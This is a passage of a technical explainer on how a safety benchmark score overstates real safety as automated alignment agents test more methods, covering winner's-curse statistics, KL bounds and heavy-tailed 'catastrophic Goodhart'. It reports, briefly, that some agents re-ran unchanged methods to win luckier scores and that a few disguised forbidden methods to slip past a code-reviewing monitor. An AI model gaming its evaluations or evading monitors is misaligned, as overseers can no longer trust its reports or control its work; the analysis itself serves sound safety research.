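# How the Gap Between a Safety Metric and Real Safety Grows with the Number of Automated Experiments

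## What it means to pick research methods by a safety score

Automated alignment research uses AI agents to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. Such an agent, called an automated alignment researcher (AAR), proposes a method, writes the code, trains a model with it and measures a safety score, with little human direction. Each cycle takes few resources, so a small team of agents can test more methods in two days than a person could check by hand, and the obvious way to choose among them is to keep the one with the highest score. That method is usually partly good and partly lucky, and it may also exploit a flaw in the score. Its score therefore tends to overstate how safe it is, and the question is how fast that overstatement grows with the number of experiments.

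Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran such a search on ten alignment failures. One was deception, which they define as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false. Five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Each agent read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator scored the model on three parts of MASK, a public benchmark for deception, and calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. (A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap.) Each agent repeated this process for up to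 48 hours. The final figure is the best result from roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues warn that it is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations".

### Proxy, target and two kinds of error

The *proxy* is the safety score used to compare the agents' methods, here the distance closed on MASK. The *target* is the real safety property that the proxy stands for, something like how rarely the model deceives its users. Each of the 150 methods is a *candidate*, and *best-of-n selection* means scoring n candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. *Divergence* is the selected candidate's proxy score minus its target value, on the same scale. If the winning method closes 60% of the distance on the benchmark and would close 45% of it in real use, the divergence is 15 points. Divergence is hard to measure because a leaderboard shows only the benchmark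 result.

For any candidate, the proxy score U breaks down into three parts:

U = V + B + e

V is the candidate's target value, B is its validity error and e is its sampling noise. The winner's divergence is its B + e. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a simpler version in which a measure equals the goal plus a single discrepancy. Separating B from e is useful because more testing reduces e but not B.

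*Sampling noise* is error from finite test items, random seeds and variation in the judge's grading. Suppose a trained model would pass 70% of the items on a benchmark with unlimited items. On 200 items, about the average size of the benchmarks in the study by Chen and colleagues, its score has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a score of 66% or 74% would be unsurprising. The standard error falls to 1.0 point on 2,000 items and 0.3 on 20,000. These must be new items, because grading the same 200 again averages out variation from the seeds and the judge but not from the choice of items. Some of the agents tried to exploit this noise by re-running an unchanged method until it scored higher, which one of them described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

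Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much such luck raises the top scores on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models shared the top score of 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points of which came from selection. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. In their theory, the inflation falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. The theory assumes a fixed pool of models, so it doesn't account for developers or agents who look at the scores and adjust.

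*Validity error* is the error that remains however many times the proxy is measured, because the proxy rewards something other than the target. Suppose the model that passes 70% of items earns 20 of those 70 points with evasive answers, which the benchmark's judge counts as honest but the model's users would not. Its real score is 50%. Testing on 20,000 items instead of 200 narrows the measured score from 70 ± 3 to 70 ± 0.3 but leaves it 20 points too high. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains a similar example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned scoring model may treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

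A simulation from outside AI safety shows how large the second kind of error can get. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. They then followed a standard procedure, fitting a predictive model to past data, choosing the policy with the best predicted outcomes, and using model predictions again to estimate its benefit. The estimated gain in employment was around 60%. Analysts often try to prevent this error by splitting the data and fitting a second model for the evaluation, but the paper shows that this can fail because the second model may repeat the first one's systematic error. If the model has the wrong form, even infinite data won't remove that error. Similarly, a safety score can keep its systematic error on fresh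 test items if the same flawed judge grades them.

Bastani and colleagues exempt one simple case, in which someone chooses among a limited number of treatments, each given to everybody, and the average outcome is an unbiased estimate of the outcome people want. Picking a training method from a list would fit this case only if the benchmark score were itself the outcome people want, which is seldom true of safety benchmarks.

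### A wider gap and a falling target

The gap between the proxy score and the target value can grow while the search is still improving safety. Suppose that going from 10 candidates to 150 raises the winner's proxy score from 50 to 65 and its target value from 45 to 52. The gap grows from 5 points to 13, but the model is safer than before. If going on to 1,500 candidates then raises the proxy score to 75 but lowers the target value to 48, the result is *overoptimization*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime where increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. People often confuse the two outcomes, but they call for different responses. If the target value is still rising, a developer should keep searching and discount the winner's score. If it has fallen, the developer should have stopped earlier, and discounting the score does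 not restore the lost safety.

There is also a middle case, in which further selection neither helps nor harms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between measure and goal among only the top-scoring options. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when that correlation goes to about zero and a strong one when it turns negative. In one of their worked examples, the measure keeps rising after the goal has levelled off. Which case applies depends on how common very large errors are.

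The name comes from *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The best-known wording, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is what this report calls the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), following work by Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which roughly match the two outcomes above. Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation. For example, a basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets players who are better than average but not as good as their height suggested. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. In the model, B then grows as the search reaches stranger candidates, instead of remaining a random error of roughly constant size. *Embedded Agency* treats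 extremal Goodhart as the harder of the two to anticipate because the change can come suddenly.

The third mechanism, causal Goodhart, covers the answer-length example. The fourth, adversarial Goodhart, occurs when the system being optimized deliberately manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial Goodhart on the grounds that the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and cautioned that its results might not hold for strong enough models. That caution matters more now, because a few of the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues tried to disguise forbidden methods to get them past the monitor that reviewed their code.

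### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Statisticians and economists knew about the sampling-noise half of the problem long before anyone scored language models. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the effect in 1971 after noticing how poorly oil companies had done on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico (Thaler, 1988, *The Winner's Curse*). Suppose a tract is worth the same to every bidder and each company's experts estimate that worth without bias. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has usually overestimated the tract's value. The effect gets worse as the number of bidders grows.

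The field evidence for the winner's curse is mixed. Thaler reports one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 in which 62% were dry and the average lease lost $192,128 in present value. A second analysis of the same lease sales, with different assumptions about discount rates and prices, found that the firms made money, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more if they had scaled down all their bids. Thaler therefore distinguishes two versions of the curse, one in which the winner loses money and one in which the winner only gets less than estimated. The second corresponds to divergence, and it can happen even when the purchase is a good one.

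Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, extended the idea from auctions to any decision that ranks options by estimated value. If three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, unbiased error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. Whoever picks that option should therefore expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

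Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported, because their simulation had an error. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007), up from 0.22 in the original paper. At that spacing, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. So a search can pick the right method more often than not and still report a score well above its true value.

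Smith and Winkler assume unbiased estimates, which means B is zero in the terms used here, but their arithmetic does not depend on the source of the errors. If validity error varies between candidates, selection will favour candidates with a large positive B just as it favours those with a large positive e. Their remedy is harder to apply to B. They propose Bayesian methods that pull high estimates back towards a prior expectation, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimates are. Researchers can measure sampling noise by repeated testing, but they cannot estimate the size of B from the proxy scores alone, so a correction based only on those scores will be too small whenever B matters.

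### Hill-climbing and KL divergence

*Hill-climbing* means repeatedly proposing changes and building on those that raise the proxy. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study its simplest form, in which a system proposes a change to its own instructions, scores it on a small set of tasks and keeps it if the score goes up. The agents working on deception did this collectively, since each could read the leaderboard and extend the code of earlier methods that had done well. Because earlier scores shaped later candidates (*adaptive selection*), the 150 methods are not independent draws. Near-copies of one method vary less than unrelated methods would, which can reduce how much selection inflates the best score, but repeated use of one small test set can increase the inflation by letting lucky results accumulate. In Hu and Tang's loops, the final score ended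 13 to 20 points above accuracy on held-out items when the test set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

*KL divergence* measures how far an optimized distribution P has moved from its starting distribution Q, and is different from the divergence defined earlier. It is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)), in units called nats, and is zero when P and Q are identical. Researchers use it because it puts training and selection on one scale, even though training has no number of candidates to count. For best-of-n selection from independent draws without ties, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, whatever distribution the draws come from. That is 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 4.0 for the best of 150 and 6.3 for the best of 1,500. When n is large, each tenfold increase in experiments adds about 2.3 nats. If luck decides part of the ranking, the distribution over methods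 moves by less than this, because some of the selection is for noise.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can calculate exactly how the gap grows with n once they assume how V, B and e vary across candidates. Repeated evaluations of the same model measure the sampling noise e but not the validity error B. In experiments on learned reward models, researchers use a second, fixed "gold" model as the target, so they can see directly whether V falls, but this V is itself a model's output. Loops like Hu and Tang's compare the selection score with accuracy on fresh items of the same kind, scored the same way. This comparison isolates the accumulated sampling noise, because any validity error is in both numbers and cancels.

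The agent runs of 2026 come closest to the situation that matters, with real safety benchmarks and over a hundred candidates per problem, but they don't measure V directly. Chen and colleagues kept a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, hidden from the agents working on deception. Its different framing can expose some of the validity error in MASK, but not any error that the two benchmarks share.

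## How the gap grows when measurement errors are well behaved

The easiest case to calculate is one in which a candidate's quality V and the total error X in its score are independent and normally distributed. The total error combines validity error and sampling noise (X = B + e), so the score is U = V + X. V has standard deviation σ_V, and X has mean zero and standard deviation σ_X. If a search draws n candidates independently from this population, the winner's average divergence has an exact formula.

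### Deriving the winner's gain

Because V and X are independent, their variances add, so σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_X². On average, the highest of n scores exceeds the mean score by σ_U·κ_n, where κ_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. We call this difference the *apparent gain* from searching.

Only part of that gain is real. Suppose a candidate scores 10 points above average. Its V may be high, its X may be high, or both, and when two independent normal variables add up to a known total, each contributes on average in proportion to its variance. If σ_V² is twice σ_X², about 6.7 of the 10 points are real. In general:

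expected V above average = (σ_V²/σ_U²) × (U above average)

The fraction σ_V²/σ_U² is the *reliability* of the proxy, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in the target. The formula applies to the winner too, because the selection depends only on the scores, and winning therefore gives no information about V beyond the winning score. Multiplying the apparent gain by the reliability gives the true gain, and the rest is divergence:

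- apparent gain = σ_U·κ_n
- true gain = (σ_V²/σ_U)·κ_n
- divergence = (σ_X²/σ_U)·κ_n

Hu and Tang use the same result to model self-improvement loops and trace it to the breeder's equation. Animal breeders predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in the offspring by multiplying that advantage by the trait's heritability.

If the candidates are all equally good, σ_V is zero and the divergence is σ_X·κ_n. Smith and Winkler's 0.85 for three equally good options is κ_3. The formulas leave out any error shared by all candidates. A benchmark that scores every method 5 points too high adds 5 points to the winner's divergence for any n, because the error does not affect the ranking.

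### The expected maximum of n draws

κ_n has a closed form only up to n = 5, and beyond that it requires numerical integration, as Cook, in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, notes. A common shortcut is √(2 ln n), which is too high at any realistic n.

| Candidates n | κ_n | √(2 ln n) | Shortcut too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
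| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 8% |

DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) give the exact values for 10,000 and 1,000,000 in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, and recommend dropping the shortcut unless n is "fantastically large". They replace it with the point that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability 0.56/n, which a spreadsheet can calculate and which is off by only 0.01 at n = 10,000. For smaller searches, Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits a polynomial in ln n that gives 2.51 for 100 candidates and 2.65 for 150. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that covers searches from 2 candidates to 100 million: κ_n ≈ (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

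The divergence therefore has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. Going from 10 candidates to a million roughly triples it. By the formula of Balakrishnan and colleagues, a search that has tried 150 candidates would need about ten million to double its divergence. A rough count of candidates is so good enough for most purposes. A developer who thinks the agents tried 150 methods when they tried 300 will be wrong about κ_n by less than 10%.

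It also follows that the real share of the apparent gain equals the reliability for every n. The true gain keeps growing with the apparent gain, so overoptimization can't happen in this model. A developer can discount the winner's score by multiplying the apparent gain by the reliability.

### A worked example

Suppose that the true safety scores of the methods in a search have a standard deviation of 4 points, that the average method passes 80% of the items on a safety benchmark, and that the benchmark has 200 items. With no validity error, σ_X is the sampling noise, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points. Then σ_U is 4.9 points and the reliability is two thirds.

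With 150 candidates, the winner scores 13.0 points above the average method, but its true advantage is 8.7 points, so the divergence is 4.3 points. With 10,000 candidates, the apparent gain is 18.9 points, the true gain is 12.6 and the divergence is 6.3. The winner is usually not the best method in the pool. The best of 150 would be 10.6 points above average, and picking by the noisy score achieves about 82% of that gain, a fraction equal to the square root of the reliability.

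These figures are averages over many searches. Across searches of 150 candidates, the gap has a mean of 4.3 points and a standard deviation of about 2.4, so a team that re-tests its winner and finds a gap of 1 or 2 points hasn't shown that the model is wrong.

The example also fails at very large n. With a million candidates, the formula gives the winner an impossible score of 103.8%, which is 23.8 points above the average of 80%. The noise also shrinks near the top of the scale, to 2.1 points for a method that passes 90% of the items, so the formulas overstate the divergence of a winner with a nearly perfect score.

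In Smith and Winkler's table for three options, the disappointment nearly vanishes when the options are far apart. It is 0.21 of a standard deviation when the true values are two standard deviations of error apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. Large searches are less favorable, because new candidates mostly fill in the range of quality instead of extending it. The top contenders get closer together as n rises, and noise continues to affect which of them wins.

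### More test items or more candidates

Quadrupling the test to 800 items halves the sampling noise to 1.4 points and raises the reliability to 0.89. With 150 candidates, the apparent gain falls from 13.0 to 11.2 points, the true gain rises from 8.7 to 10.0, and the divergence falls from 4.3 to 1.2. The divergence falls by more than half because it depends on σ_X². If the methods were all equally good, it would only halve.

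The team could instead use the same number of graded answers to test more candidates. Testing 600 methods on 200 items takes 120,000 answers, the same as testing 150 methods on 800 items. The two winners are about equally safe, with true gains of 10.1 points for the larger search and 10.0 for the smaller. But the larger search gives a much more misleading score, with a divergence of 5.1 points instead of 1.2. It also requires training four times as many models, and in most searches training costs more than grading.

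More items do not remove validity error. Adding one with a standard deviation of 3 points across methods changes the results for 150 candidates as follows:

| Test set | Validity error (SD) | Apparent gain | True gain | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items | none | 13.0 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 800 items | none | 11.2 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| 200 items | 3 points | 15.2 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| 800 items | 3 points | 13.8 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
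| Unlimited items | 3 points | 13.2 | 8.5 | 4.8 |

Even with an unlimited test set, the gap is 4.8 points, larger than the gap for the 200-item benchmark without validity error.

A developer cannot see the validity error in the proxy scores. If they subtract only the sampling noise from the spread of scores on 200 items, they will calculate a reliability of 0.76, when the true reliability is 0.48. They would then expect a true gain of 11.5 points but get 7.4.

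### A limit that does not need a bell curve

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derived a limit on selection bias that holds for many other distributions. They consider an analyst who could report any of m results and picks one after seeing the data. The error in each result must be *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ, which roughly means that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Errors with a bounded range always meet this condition for some σ. The average bias of the reported result is then at most

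σ·√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the m results, in nats. It measures how much the choice depends on the noise. If the analyst fixes the choice before seeing the data, I is zero and so is the bias. I can never exceed ln m, because a choice among m options carries at most ln m nats of information. The bias is therefore at most σ·√(2 ln m). This is the shortcut from before, which is really an upper limit that the normal case approaches as m grows.

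*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* contains a short proof of a closely related limit, in which the KL divergence K of the optimized distribution replaces the mutual information. By a general inequality from information theory, the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K). For the best of 150 draws, K is about 4.0 nats, so the limit is 2.83σ, much closer to the exact 2.65σ than the 3.17σ from √(2 ln n). The paper also reports that optimizing against a learned reward model behaves much like choosing among independent normal variables using noisy feedback, which is some evidence that the simple model is useful beyond lists of methods.

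For a real benchmark, Russo and Zou's limit is safe but loose. A pass-or-fail item scores 0 or 1, so σ is at most 0.5 per item and 3.5 points for an average over 200 items. With 150 candidates, the limit on the bias from sampling noise is 11.2 points, compared with 4.3 in the worked example. Much of the difference arises because the limit has to hold even when all the methods are equally good, a case where the bell-curve formula gives 7.5 points. Real differences between methods reduce the bias because they make the choice depend less on noise. In Russo and Zou's simulation of 1,000 results, only one of which had a real effect, the bias fell as that effect increased from one to four standard deviations.

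Russo and Zou's limit does not cover a benchmark's validity error, because they define a result's true value as its average over repeated datasets, which includes that error. The limit would cover validity errors if they were themselves random, sub-Gaussian and centred on zero. In the limit, m is the number of results the analyst might have reported, including those the analyst never calculated. When earlier scores shape later candidates, the agents could have built many more methods than the 150 they did build, so ln 150 may be too small.

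### Related candidates and errors that depend on quality

Selection has less effect when many candidates are near-copies of each other. In the extreme case, the 150 candidates are 15 distinct methods, each appearing ten times with identical errors. κ_n then falls from 2.65 to κ_15 = 1.74, and the apparent gain, true gain and divergence all shrink by about a third. Re-running one unchanged method is different, because only the noise varies between runs. Ten runs of the same method on fresh sets of 200 items would raise its best score by 4.4 points on average without making it any safer.

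Candidates can also share errors. If a team scores every method on the same 200 items and the items happen to be easy, all the scores go up together and the ranking stays the same. Hu and Tang separate this shared error from the error specific to each candidate, which made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in their loops. If half of the noise variance in the worked example were shared, the average divergence for 150 candidates would be 2.4 points instead of 4.3.

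Hu and Tang also tested how well the bell curve predicts what share of a winner's advantage is real. In nine settings, they selected candidates on 8 to 256 test items and measured them on the rest. The predicted share was off by 0.064 on average. It was too high where the true effects had extreme values, which in their data came mostly from rewrites that badly damaged performance. Such failures increase σ_V, and with it the calculated reliability, although they never come close to winning. A developer who estimates reliability from a safety search should probably leave out methods that badly damaged the model.

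The assumption that V and X are independent matters most for whether real quality rises or falls. If they are correlated, with covariance c, the real share of the apparent gain is (σ_V² + c)/σ_U², where σ_U² is now σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c. This share is negative whenever c is below −σ_V². Suppose that σ_V is 4 points, σ_X is 6 points and the correlation is −0.8, because the methods that game the judge best also do the most damage to the model's honesty. The highest-scoring of 150 candidates would then score 9.8 points above average, but its real quality would be 2.3 points below average. Overoptimization is therefore possible even when every distribution is normal, but only if the errors vary more than real quality and have a strong negative correlation with it. Validity error is the more likely source of such a correlation, because sampling noise is mostly unrelated to quality except near the top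 of the scale.

### When some candidates have noisier scores

The formulas also assume that every candidate has the same σ_X. Suppose a team tests 75 of its 150 methods on 200 items and, to save time, the other 75 on only 50. Scores from 50 items have 5.7 points of noise and a reliability of one third.

| Half of the pool | Best method's apparent gain | Best method's true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 75 methods, 200 items each | 11.8 | 7.8 |
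| 75 methods, 50 items each | 16.6 | 5.5 |

The team will usually pick a method that it tested on 50 items, and that method will usually be the worse choice. As the number of candidates n rises, the winner comes more often from the noisiest part of the pool, and the share of the apparent gain that is real falls towards the reliability of those candidates' scores.

When the errors are equally large, multiplying every candidate's advantage by the reliability leaves the ranking unchanged. The candidate with the highest score is still the best bet, and the only mistake is taking its score at face value. When the errors differ in size, the adjustment can change the ranking. Here it reduces 16.6 to 5.5 and 11.8 to 7.8, so the team should choose the method with the lower original score.

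A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the effect with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and has an accurate label. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but the commenter changed each of their labels by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Five of the nine noisy labels were above 50, and the highest was 60, so anyone who chose the box with the highest label would have got 45 coins instead of 50. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by titotal, describes the same effect in comparisons of charities, where one intervention can look better than another only because its estimate is more uncertain.

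The same issue arises when agents turn research ideas into code. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Implementation Lottery* that judging each idea by the best of several implementations favours ideas whose implementations vary a lot over equally good ideas whose implementations vary little. They had agents write several programs for each idea on 31 tabular classification tasks, then compared judging ideas by the best of three programs with judging them by the mean of the three. They found no reliable difference, but their intervals are wide enough to allow an effect of about half an accuracy point in either direction.

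The selected programs did outperform fresh implementations of the same ideas. In one of the two set-ups, they beat the baseline by 0.48 accuracy points on average, compared with 0.10 for the fresh implementations. In the other, the figures were 0.80 and 0.35. A few tasks account for most of this difference, which was only about 0.03 points on the typical task. Implementations of one idea varied by about one accuracy point in this study, so there was little variation to select on. Safety scores on small benchmarks vary more than that, and a search that mixes short and long tests creates the inequality itself.

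## What changes when a few errors are very large

Under a normal distribution, an error more than six standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in a billion draws, so even a huge search is unlikely to find one. This is why the gap grew so slowly in the last section. If a few candidates have far larger errors than the rest, searching 10,000 candidates can give a much worse result than searching 100, and the method selected may be no safer than one picked at random.

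### Light tails and heavy tails

The *tail* of a distribution is the probability that a draw exceeds some large value x. A tail is *heavy* if it falls more slowly than any exponential function e^(−ax) with a > 0, and *light* otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. Lognormal distributions, Student's t-distributions and power laws have heavy tails. Under a power law with index 3, the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, so doubling x makes exceeding it only eight times rarer.

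*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed draws is very large, it is usually because one draw is enormous, not because both are fairly large. If a candidate's error X has a heavy tail and its real quality V does not, a record score is probably almost all error.

The largest error in a pool also grows faster. With a power law of index 3, the largest of n draws lies roughly where n/x³ = 1, so it grows as the cube root of n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the cases in between, where the tail falls as e^(−x^θ). The largest draw then grows as (ln n)^(1/θ). The tail is heavy when θ is below 1. The table shows how much the average largest error grows as a search expands from 100 candidates.

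| Error distribution | Tail | 100 to 10,000 candidates | 100 to 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | light | × 1.5 | × 1.9 |
| Exponential | light | × 1.9 | × 2.8 |
| e^(−√x) | heavy | × 3.4 | × 7.3 |
| Power law, index 3 | heavy | × 4.6 | × 21.5 |

The largest of 100 power-law errors already averages 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for normal errors. For the largest of 10,000 errors, the averages are 32 and 3.9.

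### Why a KL penalty can fail

Kwa and colleagues wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model is only a proxy, developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the model they started from. They hope that a model that stays close to its starting point won't produce answers whose reward scores are badly wrong.

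Theorem 1 in the paper shows how this can fail. For any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution with an average as high as you like and a KL divergence from the first as small as you like. The proof takes a tiny amount of probability and moves it far out into the tail. Suppose scores follow a power law of index 3 that starts at 1, so that the average score is 1.5:

- Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% adds about 15 to the average and costs 0.15 nats.
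- Raising the chance of a score above 100,000 to 0.01% also adds about 15 to the average and costs 0.002 nats.

When a few errors are very large, moving a small amount of probability to even larger errors can raise the average error by the same amount with less KL divergence from the original distribution. The divergence can be made arbitrarily close to zero. With an exponential distribution of mean 1, moving probability further out would not reduce the divergence in this way, and adding about 10 to the average would still take about 10 nats.

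The penalty fails because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much likelier an outcome has become, weighted by its new probability. An outcome that happens once in 10,000 answers adds very little to the divergence, even if it used to be a billion times rarer. It adds its probability times its size to the average score, and under a heavy tail, size grows faster than the logarithm for outcomes that were originally rarer.

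By Theorem 2, if the starting distribution has a light tail, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average, and any gain in the average shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The limit of σ√(2K) in the last section is an example. Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models, which write one token at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. If the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail, there is a trained model with an enormous average reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting model.

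Together, the theorems imply what Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If real quality has a light tail and the proxy's errors have a heavy one, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. By Theorem 2, its real quality hardly changes when the divergence is that small.

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case. If real quality V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the real quality of the best model rise without limit. The theorem assumes that a best model exists for every small penalty. This is false for exponential errors, because reward minus penalty can be made arbitrarily large once the penalty is weak enough. The result is therefore safest to apply to errors with tails lighter than exponential.

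Kwa and colleagues are cautious about how likely the bad outcome is, because the low-divergence models in Theorems 1 and 3 are one family of high-scoring models and training could find others. They think that if developers maximize reward minus a KL penalty, it is more likely that both the reward and the divergence grow without limit, which leaves room for real quality to rise. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it games the reward, and how extreme the gaming is. To game the reward more extremely at the same divergence, the model has to reduce divergence elsewhere, and once the average reward is large, it loses less reward by giving up quality than by gaming less often.

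The researchers also produced the failure on purpose by training a small language model, Pythia 1B, with a fixed KL target and a heavy-tailed error added to its reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. By the end, its output was full of the word, and the proxy reward had passed a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this, and the error was artificial, so the experiment only shows that training can find a model that exploits such an error when one exists.

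Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*, which raises the probability ratios to a power and so penalizes making a rare outcome common much more heavily. For tails of the form e^(−x^θ), they prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite. Best-of-n selection has a similar limit because it can only choose among n candidates, and under these tails the winner's proxy reward grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). These bounds limit how inflated the score can get, but they don't establish whether the winner is good, and they don't cover power-law tails.

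### Keeping only the highest scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also has a second model of optimization, which accepts only candidates with scores above a threshold t and then raises t. Best-of-n selection is closer to this model, because the highest-scoring of 150 methods is roughly a method from the top 1/150 of scores.

By Theorem 5, if X has a heavy tail, the average V of the accepted candidates returns to the average V of the whole pool as t rises, so extreme selection gives the same real quality as no selection. The theorem requires V and X to be independent, X to meet a condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness, and V to have a clearly lighter tail than X. By Theorem 6, if X has a tail lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the accepted candidates rises without limit, as in the normal model of the last section.

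To see where the difference comes from, suppose method A has a true quality of 1 and method B has a true quality of 0. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 from A and 10 from B. The table shows how many times more likely A is than B to pass each threshold.

| Score threshold | Normal errors (SD 1) | Exponential errors (mean 1) | Power-law errors (index 3, starting at 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
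| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 310 million | 2.7 | 1.17 |

With normal errors, the ratio of the better method's chance of passing to the worse method's grows as the threshold gets stricter. With exponential errors, the ratio stays the same at every threshold. With power-law errors, it falls towards 1, so a very high score gives almost no information about which method is better.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version of these results for when real quality has an upper limit, as is usual for safety. As n grows, the winner's average quality approaches the maximum under normal errors, levels off below it under Laplace errors (exponential in both directions), and falls back to the pool average under heavy-tailed errors. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, t-distributed errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom always produced a peak and then a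 decline. With 30 degrees of freedom, which is still a heavy tail, quality rose throughout, so a search may have to be very large before the decline appears. They warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest pool tested.

Kwa and colleagues ran a similar simulation with up to 65,536 candidates. Real quality had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the reliability was 80%, which would be excellent for a real benchmark. With normal errors, the winner's real quality kept rising. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six combinations. Current agent searches are about that size, although nobody has shown that their errors resemble the simulated ones.

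Heavy-tailed errors do less harm if real quality has an even heavier tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes earlier work that calls this case *benign Goodhart*, in which optimization remains useful. This might happen in a search where most methods do very little and a few work extremely well. A ceiling on safety scores limits how far the best methods can exceed the rest, which makes this case less likely.

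Selection can also fail when errors are light-tailed, if the errors depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy has an error with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of quality and are never heavy-tailed. But the highest scores go to mediocre candidates with large errors, so the average V of the accepted candidates falls toward zero as the threshold rises.

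Gui and colleagues prove the more general result that, when errors are normally distributed and their size varies with quality, extreme selection picks whatever quality level has the noisiest scores. If that level is below average, the winner is worse than a random pick. This happened in their simulations even when the proxy ranked two candidates correctly 83% of the time. In safety work, it could happen if a benchmark were least reliable for the worst-behaved models, for example because a deceptive model's answers are harder to grade.

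### Tests on real reward models

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two: one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is.

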